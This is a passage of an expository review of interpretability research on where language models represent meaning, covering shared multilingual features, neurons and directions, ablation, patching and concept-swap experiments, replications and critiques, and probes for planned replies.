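Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, tested more directly whether translations lead to similar activations. They used 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences and compared the similarity within each pair to the similarity between unrelated sentences. The difference was largest in the middle layers. The tilt towards one language depended on the training data. When Llama-3, another model trained mostly on English, processed Chinese text, its activations were closer to the English version of the next word than to the Chinese one from about layer 17 to layer 31. The pattern reversed for Baichuan-2, which was trained mostly on Chinese. BLOOM, whose training languages were more balanced, had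 no clear dominant language in its middle layers, where the tokens nearest to its activations were mostly symbols with no obvious meaning. Translations still produced similar activations in BLOOM, so a model can share content between languages without leaning towards one of them.

Wu and colleagues also tested arithmetic. The activations for "5+3" were more similar to those for "two plus six" than to those for sums with other values. As with the earlier pair of questions about Paris, the shared answer can explain this similarity, but shared wording can't.

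Researchers have since looked for individual features that languages share. When Claude Haiku 3.5 gave the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese, many of the same features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages, while other features determined the language of the answer. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) used sparse autoencoders on Llama-3-8B and the multilingual model Aya, and found features for grammatical concepts that very different languages share.

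Negation is a harder case because languages express it differently. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* took a direction from pairs of English sentences that differed only in the word "not". In six models, adding this direction during translation negated 48% to 100% of sentences, depending on the model and source language, and subtracting it removed negation in 77% to 99%. Random directions typically had no effect. In the three models with published sparse autoencoders, one sparse feature was enough to control negation across languages. The direction also seems to represent more than the word "not". The models had translated 44 negative Chinese sentences with words such as "unwilling", and subtracting the direction reversed the meaning of 68% of them, for example by changing "unwilling" to "want".

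Models seem to share features across languages even when English does not dominate the training data and act as a bridge. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained models on different mixtures of languages. Features were highly similar across languages, and language-specific features in the later layers turned the result into words. Models never trained on English had the same structure.

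Representations shared across languages can still depend on which languages a model learned. For *Double Trouble* (2026), researchers trained 40 models, including bilingual ones that learned English and one of eight other languages. They then measured where 1,000 English concepts, such as "wedding dress", fell on 50 scales of meaning. The bilingual models differed from the English-only models in where they placed the concepts, and these differences were larger than those among the English-only models. Different second languages could push the same concept towards opposite ends of a scale. The differences remained after the researchers aligned the models' activations, so different coordinate systems don't fully explain them.

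The evidence for shared content is strong, but that content carries traces of the languages a model has learned. Some bias towards English is to be expected in a model trained mostly on English. For locating meaning, the sharing matters more than the bias. If a model kept a separate state for each language, a researcher would have to locate the concept of France separately in each one. With shared content, one direction may represent "France", "Frankreich" and 法国.

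### Token positions

A model can represent a query's meaning only at positions where it has read enough of the query. For "Which teams had France beaten?", three positions are natural places to look.

| Position | Text available there | What else the activation may represent |
|---|---|---|
| "France" | "Which teams had France" | The word itself and a prediction of the next one |
| "?" | The whole query | A prediction of what follows the question |
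| The token that opens the assistant's turn | The whole query, and the fact that a reply is due | The content and manner of the reply |

Content that belongs to a single word may be easiest to find at that word. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* compared the negated verb with the last token of the sentence, usually a full stop. In preliminary experiments, sparse features chosen at the verb gave more consistent control over negation. In "We will not finish the chapter tonight", the model has processed "not" by the time it reaches "finish", but it hasn't processed "the chapter tonight", so this position is suitable for finding the negation but not the meaning of the whole sentence.

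To study whole sentences, researchers have mostly read activations at the last token, as Wendler and colleagues did with translation prompts and Wu and colleagues did with pairs of sentences. The similarity between translations shows that sentence-level content reaches the last token. Neither group compared that token with other positions, so the content may also be present elsewhere.

Attention can copy content from one position to many others, and it appears to do so often. Each layer runs several attention calculations in parallel, called heads. Gurnee and colleagues looked for heads in the middle band that copy J-lens directions strongly and without scrambling them, then switched off the top 1%. At the most affected layers, 67% of the top 25 J-lens words at a position survived, compared with 86% when they switched off the same number of randomly chosen heads. The model's top prediction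 for the next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads. Some of the readable content at a token had therefore come from earlier tokens, and much of it wasn't there to predict the next word. Content that a probe can read from one token may also be available at many others.

The token that opens the assistant's turn is convenient to study because it is the same in every conversation, but its activation may be about the reply as much as the query. Gurnee and colleagues instructed Sonnet 4.5 to play 40 characters. At the "Assistant" token, "disclaimer" and "fictional" frequently ranked near the top of the J-lens list. They did not rank highly when the model played its usual role, or when the base model, the version without post-training, processed the same transcripts. The word "disclaimer" appeared in none of these conversations. The readout seems to relate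 to the coming reply, and a researcher could easily mistake it for the meaning of the user's query.

### What post-training changes in the user's turn

Moving back to the user's own words doesn't avoid this problem. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' examples, a user reports having taken either 1,000 mg of the painkiller Tylenol, a standard dose, or 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose, and adds "all my pain is gone". They compared the J-lens readouts at the word "is", before the user has asked for anything.

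| Model | After 1,000 mg | After 8,000 mg |
|---|---|---|
| Base | "pain", "now", "feels" | "pain", "now", "feels" |
| Post-trained | "safely", "safe", "maximum" | "unsafe", "dangerous", "WARNING" |

The base model's readout concerns the current sentence, while the post-trained model's readout is an assessment of the dose like the one the assistant would give in its reply. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the base model also represents the danger, but only once it begins writing the response.

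The same thing happened with nine messages in which a user mentions a recent death while asking about something practical, such as how to preserve a relative's letters. Both models wrote sympathetic replies, and words such as "sorry" and "grief" topped their J-lens lists as they wrote. In the post-trained model, these words also ranked at or near the top while it was still reading the message, higher than in the base model. Gurnee and colleagues had suspected this might happen because an assistant, unlike a base model, doesn't have to predict what the user will write next, so it can use those activations to prepare its reply. The sample is small and the researchers chose the reaction words in advance, but wording alone can't easily explain the Tylenol example, because the text after the dose is identical.

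A position in the user's message therefore represents more than what the user means. "Dangerous" is the assistant's judgement, and the user may not know that the dose was dangerous. A probe for the user's worry about an overdose could succeed by detecting the assistant's worry instead. One way to check would be to include both users who know they have taken too much and users who don't. The example also shows that the model doesn't necessarily represent a word's meaning at that word's position, since the assessment of the dose was readable at "is", several words after the dose.

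### Neurons, directions and sparse features

The smallest candidate for a unit of meaning is a neuron. Neurons belong to the feed-forward part of a layer. For each neuron i, the model computes a single number aᵢ from the current activation and multiplies it by an output vector wᵢ, which stays fixed after training. The feed-forward part then adds the results to the residual stream:

x ← x + a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

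Suppose the France direction is (0.6, 0, 0.8), as in the earlier example. A single neuron with that output vector could add it. Two neurons with output vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) could add the same vector if their values were 0.6 and 0.8, and each might also contribute to other concepts. France is a single direction in both cases, but it is local to one neuron in the first and distributed over two in the second.

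For several years most researchers assumed that neurons typically respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) gave the example of a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are called polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using slightly overlapping directions. On this view, researchers should study directions, which they can find with sparse autoencoders. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, August 2026) still assumed that neurons are polysemantic.

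Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues that the field misread the evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, started a project at OpenAI in 2023 that could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons by its most generous measure. His new estimate, based on preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, counts a neuron's positive and negative values separately. By that count, about 90% have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% aren't yet understood. Apparently unrelated jobs often have a common history. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" went on to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

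The 90% depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. A neuron for the *Titanic* also has small values for other voyages and for steam engines, which could be called one job or several. In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report a measurement that avoids this question. In another Qwen model, they set the weakest 92.2% of neuron values to zero at every step, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons, which a second model used to judge with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage. However, the comparison passages were random text, which makes the task fairly easy. Tigges and colleagues also say that some neurons really are polysemantic.

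Even if 92% of neurons are dispensable at a given token, the remaining 8% can still be a large number. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs to keep its error from rising by more than 2.9%. The necessary share fell as models grew, from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family, but the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. So a query's content might be distributed over thousands of neurons even if each one is easy to describe.

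Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, come to a similar view by studying what neurons add instead of what activates them. They applied the J-lens to neurons' output vectors. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, though it looks polysemantic from its inputs. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also moved outputs from one layer to another and found that a neuron's output meant roughly the same thing at most layers.

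The John neuron is easy to interpret, but it seems to represent a word more than a meaning, because the program and the evangelist share only the name. A neuron that adds "France" would be better evidence of where a query's meaning is represented if it were also active for "Frankreich" and for a question that describes the country without naming it.

Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so facts are distributed in this sense. But the neurons involved generally represented related concepts, so a researcher can still interpret what each one contributes. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they found that single neurons could steer a model about as well as trained methods, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This is probably because a classifier can combine evidence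 from many neurons, which it would need to do if the content were spread among them.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that explanations using neurons could be as sparse as explanations using sparse autoencoders, a closer match than earlier work suggested. About a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. Neurons also have the advantage of being part of the original model.

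Directions are still necessary. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models pack concepts into overlapping directions in the residual stream, where there is much more need for compression, but not in the neurons, where the interference would cause too much noise. If she is right, neurons could be the better unit for studying how a model computes that a question is about France, and directions the better unit for reading the result from an activation. An activation sums contributions from a great many neurons, which can't be identified from the total.

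Later layers can treat a stronger version of a direction as something else entirely, whereas the earlier example assumed that adding more of the France direction means more France. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. He also trained two vectors that each steer towards one task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated third. Because he trained these vectors to behave this way, they may be unlike the directions that models use in ordinary conversation. Still, a researcher who has found a direction for France at one strength would need to test it at others before calling it the unit that represents France.

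## Testing whether the model uses what was found

A direction that tracks France across hundreds of questions may still have no effect on the answers. To find out whether a model uses the direction, a researcher has to change the model's activation along it and see whether the reply changes in a way that fits what the direction supposedly represents. Li and colleagues did this in 2021 with a model's representations of beakers, and the J-lens now allows similar tests for almost any concept with a one-word name.

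### Ways of changing an activation

Ablation removes a pattern. If d is a direction of length 1 and h is an activation, the ablated activation is

h − (h · d) d

This is the subtraction that removed France from (3, 1, 2) in the earlier example.

Steering adds a pattern instead:

h + α d

The number α sets the strength of the steering. Steering can show that a direction can change the reply, but not that the model was already using it, because the researcher has added something that may not have been there before.

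With activation patching, the new values come from another run. A researcher runs the model on "What is the capital of France?" and "What is the capital of Italy?", then copies an activation from the first run into the second at the same layer and token. If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", something in that activation carries the difference between the questions. Patching only some directions narrows this down. If P is the projection onto those directions, the patched activation is

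h_Italy + P(h_France − h_Italy)

An interchange intervention is a patch that tests whether a model follows a proposed algorithm. Suppose the algorithm first identifies the country and then looks up whatever the user asked about it. A researcher could copy the values along the supposed country directions from a run on "What is the currency of France?" into a run on "What is the capital of Italy?" If the model follows the algorithm, it should now answer "Paris". An answer of "the euro" would mean the patch had also carried over the request for a currency.

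| Method | What changes | What a positive result shows | A useful control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | One pattern drops to zero | The reply depended on the pattern | Remove an unrelated concept's direction |
| Steering | A pattern becomes stronger | The pattern can affect the reply | Add random vectors of the same length, at several strengths |
| Activation patching | Part of an activation takes its value from another run | That part carries something that differs between the runs | Patch from a reworded version of the same question, which should change nothing |
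| Interchange intervention | As in patching, but an algorithm predicts the new answer | That part plays the role of one step in the algorithm | Try the same procedure on a network that can't do the task |

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, ran the ablation control on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model. They took questions that the model had answered correctly and removed the J-lens direction for the concept each question was about. The model still answered 72% of them correctly, compared with 100% when they removed an unrelated word's direction instead. The errors therefore came from removing that particular concept's direction, although the model usually answered correctly without it.

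### Swapping two concepts

Most of the experiments in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* use a swap, which exchanges the amounts of two concepts in an activation and leaves everything else alone. Suppose an activation has three numbers, the first being the strength of "spider" and the second the strength of "ant". The swap turns

(3, 1, 5) into (1, 3, 5)

The third number stands for everything else in the activation, and it stays at 5.

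J-lens directions usually overlap, so the general method needs an extra step to separate their contributions to the activation. Suppose the spider direction is v_s = (1, 0, 0), the ant direction is v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the activation is (3.6, 0.8, 5). The activation equals 3v_s + 1v_t + (0, 0, 5), so the amounts to exchange are 3 and 1. The dot products with the two directions are larger, 3.6 and 2.8, because each also includes the overlap with the other direction. After the swap, the activation is 1v_s + 3v_t + (0, 0, 5), or (2.8, 2.4, 5).

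For any two directions, the formula is

c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V is the matrix with columns v_s and v_t. Multiplying h by V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, gives c, the amounts of v_s and v_t that together best approximate h. σ swaps these two amounts. In the example, c is (3, 1) and σ(c) is (1, 3).

### Changing a step that the model doesn't write down

Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant" inside the model at every token position, the answer became 6. Neither animal is named in the prompt or the reply, so the swap must have changed something the model had inferred.

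They repeated this with 50 questions that each required an unstated intermediate fact, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The answer that matched the replacement became the model's top choice in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In another example, they asked the model in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"), and it answered 大 ("big"). Swapping the directions for the English words "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to 长 ("long"). The model was therefore using a representation that the English words share with the Chinese answer. The similarity between translations could not establish that the model uses this representation.

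If a representation of France is general, one swap should work for many questions about the country. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent to those for China. In a larger test with countries, months, animals and number words, this kind of swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials. Countries worked best and numbers worst. The model may do simple arithmetic without using the J-lens directions, or it may represent small numbers along directions that the J-lens doesn't find. Swaps also tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-lens, which left little to exchange.

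A successful swap doesn't prove that the model reasoned in two steps. The direction for "spider" might overlap with the one for "8", and "ant" with "6", in which case swapping the animals would also swap the answers. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the intermediate concepts with swapping the answers themselves, at different layers. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concepts took effect earlier, by about 17% of the model's depth. If those swaps had worked by changing the answers directly, both effects should have begun at the same depth.

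This check gave a different result on another model. Anthropic published invited comments on the study by outside researchers as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One commentator, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, raises the possibility that a model has a general direction for Frenchness, which gives "France" when combined with a direction for countries and "Paris" when combined with one for capitals. The model could then name the capital of the country that makes champagne without identifying the country as a separate step.

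Nanda thinks this is unlikely to explain the Claude results, because if it did, the two kinds of swap should have worked about equally well at the same layers. But when he and two junior researchers tried the test on Qwen3.6-27B, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate. He suspects that their questions were too easy and included too many pairs like France and Paris. On such questions, a swap that changes the answer is weak evidence of a separate intermediate step.

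Nanda found an experiment with two options, A and B, more convincing. The prompt gave Claude a history of choices ending in A, told it that the last outcome had made it happy or sad, and asked it to consider whether to repeat the choice or switch. At the end of the prompt, the J-lens showed words such as "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. Swapping these contents between the two versions reversed both choices. A representation of Frenchness or a leaked answer can't easily explain this, because "switch" leads to B only when combined with the history.

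### The small part of a concept that affects the answer

Gurnee and colleagues also tested how much the parts of a concept outside the J-space affect the answer. They split each of the "Tell me about" concept vectors from Sonnet 4.5, described earlier, into its J-space component, which accounts for 6% to 7% of the variance, and the remainder, which accounts for about 93%.

They then asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. When they swapped the J-lens direction for its choice with the direction for another item, the new item appeared among the model's top five answers in 88% of trials. In one case, the model had chosen soccer but reported rugby after the swap. Swaps along the J-space components of the concept vectors succeeded in 59% of trials, while swaps along the much larger remainders succeeded in 5%. The researchers scaled all the changes to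 the same size, so size doesn't explain the difference in success rates.

Even that 5% seems to have depended on the J-space. A change outside the J-space could cause later layers to recompute the concept and add it back along the J-lens directions. When the researchers blocked this by holding the relevant J-lens strengths at their original values at every layer and position, the effect of the remainders fell to zero.

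The split was less extreme for questions with an unstated step. For these, the researchers built a direction for each intermediate concept by averaging activations over prompts that implied it in different ways. Swapping along the J-space part of these directions changed the answer in 61% of 90 trials, about the same as swapping the J-lens directions themselves (60%). Swapping along the rest changed the answer in 28% of trials, but in 6% when the researchers held the J-lens strengths fixed.

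The variance a component accounts for is therefore a poor guide to its importance for a particular task. But the other 93% of a concept vector may still matter for other tasks, because these experiments tested only naming and multi-step questions, and the model uses information about a text's subject for more than those two tasks.

### A Spanish passage and French answers

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether different tasks depend on the same representation by giving Sonnet 4.5 short passages without naming the language. They asked it to name the language, answer questions that depended on the language, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages partway through. They ran each task normally, then again with a swap across the tokens of the question. For a Spanish passage, the swap exchanged "Spanish" and "French".

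| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes, after the researchers insert a French sentence | Yes | Yes |

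Across eight passages, the model's answers about the language and related facts changed to match the swap in essentially every trial. The swap had little effect on how the model continued the passage or detected a change of language.

The name of the language, "Spanish", appeared in the J-lens at similar rates in every kind of task, so someone who only read the activations could reasonably have concluded that the model was using it each time. The swap shows that the model used this representation to answer questions about the language but needed something else to write in it.

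So a model can carry the same content in more than one place, for different uses. *J-Space* describes two routes, one for automatic language processing and one for explicit report and flexible reasoning. The experiment doesn't identify the automatic route, which may run through directions outside the J-space or through other tokens. The swap covered the question, and a transformer can still continue a Spanish text by attending to the Spanish words in the passage.

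A second experiment, with eleven passages, used the fact that a model has to track the number of characters in each line to continue a text with regular line breaks. When Sonnet 4.5 continued such texts, no numbers appeared in the J-lens, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared at twenty positions in one passage, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from F to S. The model apparently had the count in both cases, but represented it along J-lens directions only when a question required it to.

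How a model uses a concept can also depend on the layer. Dehaene and Naccache suggested a test in which a passage mentions croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, and the model is told to name either the implied country or a different one. The Anthropic team removed the J-lens direction for the implied country at two depths within the middle band. In the later layers, this made the model less likely to name that country under either instruction. In the earlier layers, it hardly affected the model's ability to name the country when asked, but when told to name a different one, the model gave the implied country about five times as often. The earlier representation of France therefore seems to be necessary for avoiding the answer "France" but not for giving it.

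Removing the J-space contents as a whole produced a similar division. The researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every token across a band of layers, except those for words the model was likely to output next, so that the removal wouldn't simply prevent the model from saying the answer. With the widest band of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. Sentiment classification, multiple-choice knowledge questions and finding answers in a given text were almost unaffected. The quality of translations, summaries and sonnets fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5.

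The model's performance on mathematics problems fell much less when it could write out its working than when it had to answer immediately. The researchers think the written steps replace some of what the model would otherwise hold in its activations. If a chat model writes a long chain of reasoning before its reply, some of the content may therefore be in that text instead of the J-space.

### Reports of injected concepts

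In another experiment, the researchers injected a concept unrelated to the conversation into Sonnet 4.5's activations and checked whether the model could name it. They told the model that someone might have injected a "thought" and asked what it was. Even when they had injected nothing, if they began the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, the most likely next word was "elephant". The J-lens had already shown "elephant" while the model was reading the question, which suggested that the model took its answer from that earlier representation.

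They then added the J-lens direction for another word, such as "lightning", at every token of the user's message. In a test with 100 concepts, the model named the injected concept in most trials. It didn't say "lightning" elsewhere in the reply, so the injection hadn't simply raised that word's probability everywhere. Injecting the part of a concept vector outside the J-space rarely produced a correct report, even at several times the strength.

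Wang and Reid couldn't reproduce this on Qwen3.6-27B, where even the most successful injected concept ranked only 173rd among the model's possible words. They also tested two looped models, which run the same layers several times before producing each word. Huginn never reported an injected concept (0 of 97), while Ouro's top answer was correct 31% of the time. Only Ouro had been trained to produce a readable output after every loop.

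When Wang and Reid swapped an item that a model was already about to name, the new item reached the top five in 69% to 98% of trials across all three models. Redirecting something the model is about to say seems much easier than getting it to report something new. The ability to report injected concepts may therefore depend on how developers trained a particular model, and a model that lacks this ability may still be able to use the same directions when answering ordinary questions.

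### How an intervention can mislead

An intervention can push an activation into a state that no real text would produce. In the first worked example, doubling the change would turn (3, 1, 5) into (−1, 5, 5), giving the activation a negative amount of "spider" and more "ant" than it originally had "spider". When Gurnee and colleagues doubled the strength of their swaps, successes rose from 76 to 101 of the 192 trials. The extra successes show that the directions can control the answer, but they are weaker evidence of what the model does on its own.

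Errors in the direction make this worse. Nanda notes that a J-lens direction is an approximation, so removing it removes only part of the concept. Subtracting more can compensate, but it also removes more of anything else the direction includes by mistake. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports that erasing the direction for a false claim in Minerva-7B made the reply worse in 3 of 25 cases, and concludes that the J-lens is more useful for reading than for intervening. *Understanding AI from the Inside* is more positive, and lists the usefulness of J-lens directions for steering as an advantage over earlier lenses. Both views can be right if a direction can be accurate enough to redirect many answers without cleanly isolating one concept.

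Even a patch that seems precise can be misleading. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Makelov and colleagues describe an illusion in which a patch changes the answer even though the model doesn't normally use the patched direction. The illusion requires both a disconnected direction, which varies with the concept but doesn't affect the output, and a dormant direction, which could affect the output but normally stays constant.

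Suppose the first number in an activation is 1 for questions about France and −1 for questions about Italy, and nothing later in the model depends on it. The second number is 0 for both countries, but if it ever rose to 1, later layers would produce "Paris". The model normally identifies the country using some other part of the activation. A researcher now patches the direction d = (0.71, 0.71), which mixes the two numbers, from the France run into the Italy run:

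- The Italy activation is (−1, 0) and the France activation is (1, 0), so the difference is (2, 0).
- The part of that difference along d is (1, 1).
- Adding it to the Italy activation gives (0, 1).

The second number has gone from 0 to 1, and the model answers "Paris". The patch switched on the second number using only the difference in the first, so the result wrongly suggests that d represents the country. Patching either number on its own would not have changed the answer, so splitting the direction into parts is one way to expose this. Patching more directions at once does not rule out the illusion, as Makelov and colleagues show.

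J-lens swaps are less exposed to this problem than directions that a researcher has trained to make a patch succeed, because the J-lens is computed without reference to any particular swap. But the lens identifies directions that would affect the output if they changed, and some of these could be dormant in ordinary text. The Spanish experiment offers some reassurance, because the swap affected only the tasks that depended on identifying the language, and an arbitrary disruption would probably have affected other tasks too.

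Models can also recover from an intervention, which makes a used representation look unused. Wang and Reid observed this in Ouro, which runs its 48 layers four times. When they removed a concept's direction during the second loop only, the model still gave every answer it had got right before, because later loops recomputed the concept from the rest of the text. Swapping the concept for another in the second loop alone succeeded in 21% of trials, compared with 38% when they repeated the swap in all the remaining loops. In the failed trials, the new answer typically rose to 7th place by the end of the second loop and then fell to 44th, while the original returned to first.

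If a small ablation has no effect, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use what was removed. Removing ten directions instead of one from Ouro's second loop left only 14% of its correct answers intact. An ordinary transformer has no loops, but its later layers can recompute a missing concept by attending to earlier tokens. Gurnee and colleagues therefore applied many of their swaps across a band of layers and at every position.

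### Replications and objections

Several of the main results hold up on Qwen3.6-27B, though less consistently than on Claude.

| Test | Claude | Qwen, Nanda's team | Qwen, Wang and Reid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the item a model is about to name (new item in the top five) | 88% | Weak but positive effect | 69% |
| Swap the unstated step in a question (new answer comes first) | 54% to 70% | Some effect, but swapping the answer worked better | 52% |
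| Swap the subject of a question, such as France (new answer comes first) | 40% | Not reported | 42% |
| Inject a concept and ask for it | Named in most trials | Not reported | No success |

The 52% is better than it looks, because Qwen answered only 63% of those questions correctly without any intervention. Nanda's team also reproduced the multilingual results, but not the arithmetic or poetry results. Nanda says this may be because the team made mistakes or because their model was less capable.

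Nanda's team also noticed that on ambiguous messages, the J-lens for Qwen often showed Chinese phrases that mean "what does this mean". One such message was the pun "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat." Normally the model explained the double meaning of "beat", but when the team steered it away from these phrases, it sometimes missed the joke and described the health benefits of eggs. The team chose that pair of replies as an illustration, but across repeated trials the steered model also recognised puns, rhymes and wordplay less often. Steering at a single position didn't work, and ablation mostly didn't either. Nanda considers the finding preliminary because it is hard to rule out that the steering simply damaged the model.

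*Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, an essay in The Intrinsic Perspective mainly about consciousness, makes the sharpest objection. It argues that the J-lens measures how much an activation affects the model's words, so we should expect the contents of J-space to be reportable. It adds that the much simpler logit lens captures a good deal of the same structure, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge.

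This is a fair criticism of the naming experiments. The J-lens selects the directions that best promote particular words, so those directions should be better than the rest of a concept vector at making the model say "rugby". The criticism is less persuasive for questions with an unstated step. The direction for "ant" promotes the word "ant", but the answer changed to 6, so later layers must have used the animal to find the number of legs. The Intrinsic Perspective replies that reportable information would naturally also be useful for reasoning. That may be true, but the definition of the lens doesn't guarantee it, so it would be a discovery about how models represent concepts.

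In their part of the commentary, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues accept that some representations are available for both reasoning and report, but question whether these form a single system. Arithmetic and stories might use different sets of representations, each with its own mechanism, and the J-lens would still pick up both sets because both can affect future words. They also suspect that the J-space only approximates the set of representations that matters. A model might have separate representations for a dog that does something and a dog that something happens to, but its vocabulary has only the word "dog" for both.

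That limitation affects the question "Which teams had France beaten?" A researcher can swap "France" for "Italy" and check whether the answer changes to the teams Italy had beaten. There is no J-lens direction for being the winner, so the same method can't turn the question into "Which teams had beaten France?" None of these swaps tested whether a model represents who did what to whom.

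## Testing for a planned reply

When a chat model answers "The capital of France is Paris", it produces five words before "Paris". It may have represented the city before the first of those words, or worked out the answer only at the end of the sentence. The reply would look the same either way, so researchers have searched the activations for signs of a plan, though they don't all define "plan" the same way.

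### What would count as a plan

The weakest claim is that part of the reply can be predicted from the activations for the prompt. Even if this is true, the model may not use that information. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) therefore set two conditions for planning in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. The conditions apply to an input of n tokens and a model with an internal representation of some word or concept t.

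- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to output t at position n + k, where k > 1, so at least one other token comes first.
- **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to output words that prepare for t, so that t fits when it arrives.

Their example is the text "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model might already represent Austin at the word "Texas", and removing that representation might stop it from saying "Austin" later. That would be forward planning but probably not backward planning, because "is" comes next whatever the capital is called. The France question has the same limitation. A question whose answer is "an elephant" is a better test, because the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before the noun.

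*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two terms a little more loosely. Under its definitions, the early state only has to encode some property of the later word, such as its rhyme, and the words in between only have to make the later word more likely.

| Claim | What a researcher has to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The reply is predictable | A probe on the prompt's activations predicts something about the reply | The probe predicts "elephant" |
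| Forward planning | Changing an early state changes a later word | The answer changes from "elephant" to "whale" |
| Backward planning | The same change alters the words in between to suit the new one | "An" also changes to "a" |

### Predicting a reply before its first word

Activations contain some information about tokens beyond the next one. In *Future Lens* (2023), Pal, Sun and colleagues used linear approximations to predict such tokens from a single activation, though they didn't call this planning. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) contrasts two explanations, called pre-caching and breadcrumbs. Under pre-caching, a model might compute something now because it will help with later tokens, whereas under breadcrumbs it might compute only what is useful for the next token, and the results happen to be useful later as well.

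Suppose a model is continuing "She opened her umbrella because". A representation of rain helps the model predict "it" as the next word. A probe could use the same representation to predict that "raining" will appear a few tokens later, even if the model had not planned that word.

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, looked much further ahead, at properties of an entire reply. They used four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2 families, along with their base versions. They saved the activations each model uses to compute the first word of its reply, let the model write the reply, and trained small multilayer probes to predict six properties of the reply from those activations.

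| Property of the reply | The model's task | Layers where the probes did best |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | Follow an ordinary instruction | Middle |
| Number of reasoning steps | Solve a maths problem step by step | Middle |
| Which animal appears | Continue a story with a sentence that introduces an animal | Late |
| Final multiple-choice answer | Explain first, then answer | Late |
| Whether the answer is correct | Answer a difficult multiple-choice question | Similar in all but the first few |
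| Whether the model's verdict fits the facts | Discuss a statement, then agree or disagree | Similar in all but the first few |

The predicted lengths and numbers of steps correlated strongly with the real ones for the chat models, and more weakly for the base models. The probes predicted the other four properties better than random guessing for both kinds of model. Probes trained on one dataset also worked on another, though less well. Within each family, the replies of larger models were easier to predict.

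Beating random guessing is weak evidence that a model has planned its reply, because a classifier given only the words of the prompt might also predict some of these properties. A complicated maths problem probably needs more steps, and a story that opens beside a pond is more likely to introduce a duck. Testing on a second dataset doesn't rule out this explanation, because complicated problems need more steps in both datasets.

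In one study, the advantage of activations over text in predicting correct answers depended on how the two were compared. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used Ouro, the model that runs its layers several times, and predicted from the first 48 tokens of its reasoning whether its answer would be right. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one. On replies that hadn't yet stated an answer, the activations gave 0.758 and simple features of the text gave 0.515, which is close to guessing. But another method that used only the visible text predicted which questions the model would get right about as well as the activations did. The activations still did better at comparing two answers to the same question, where the difficulty of the question can't help.

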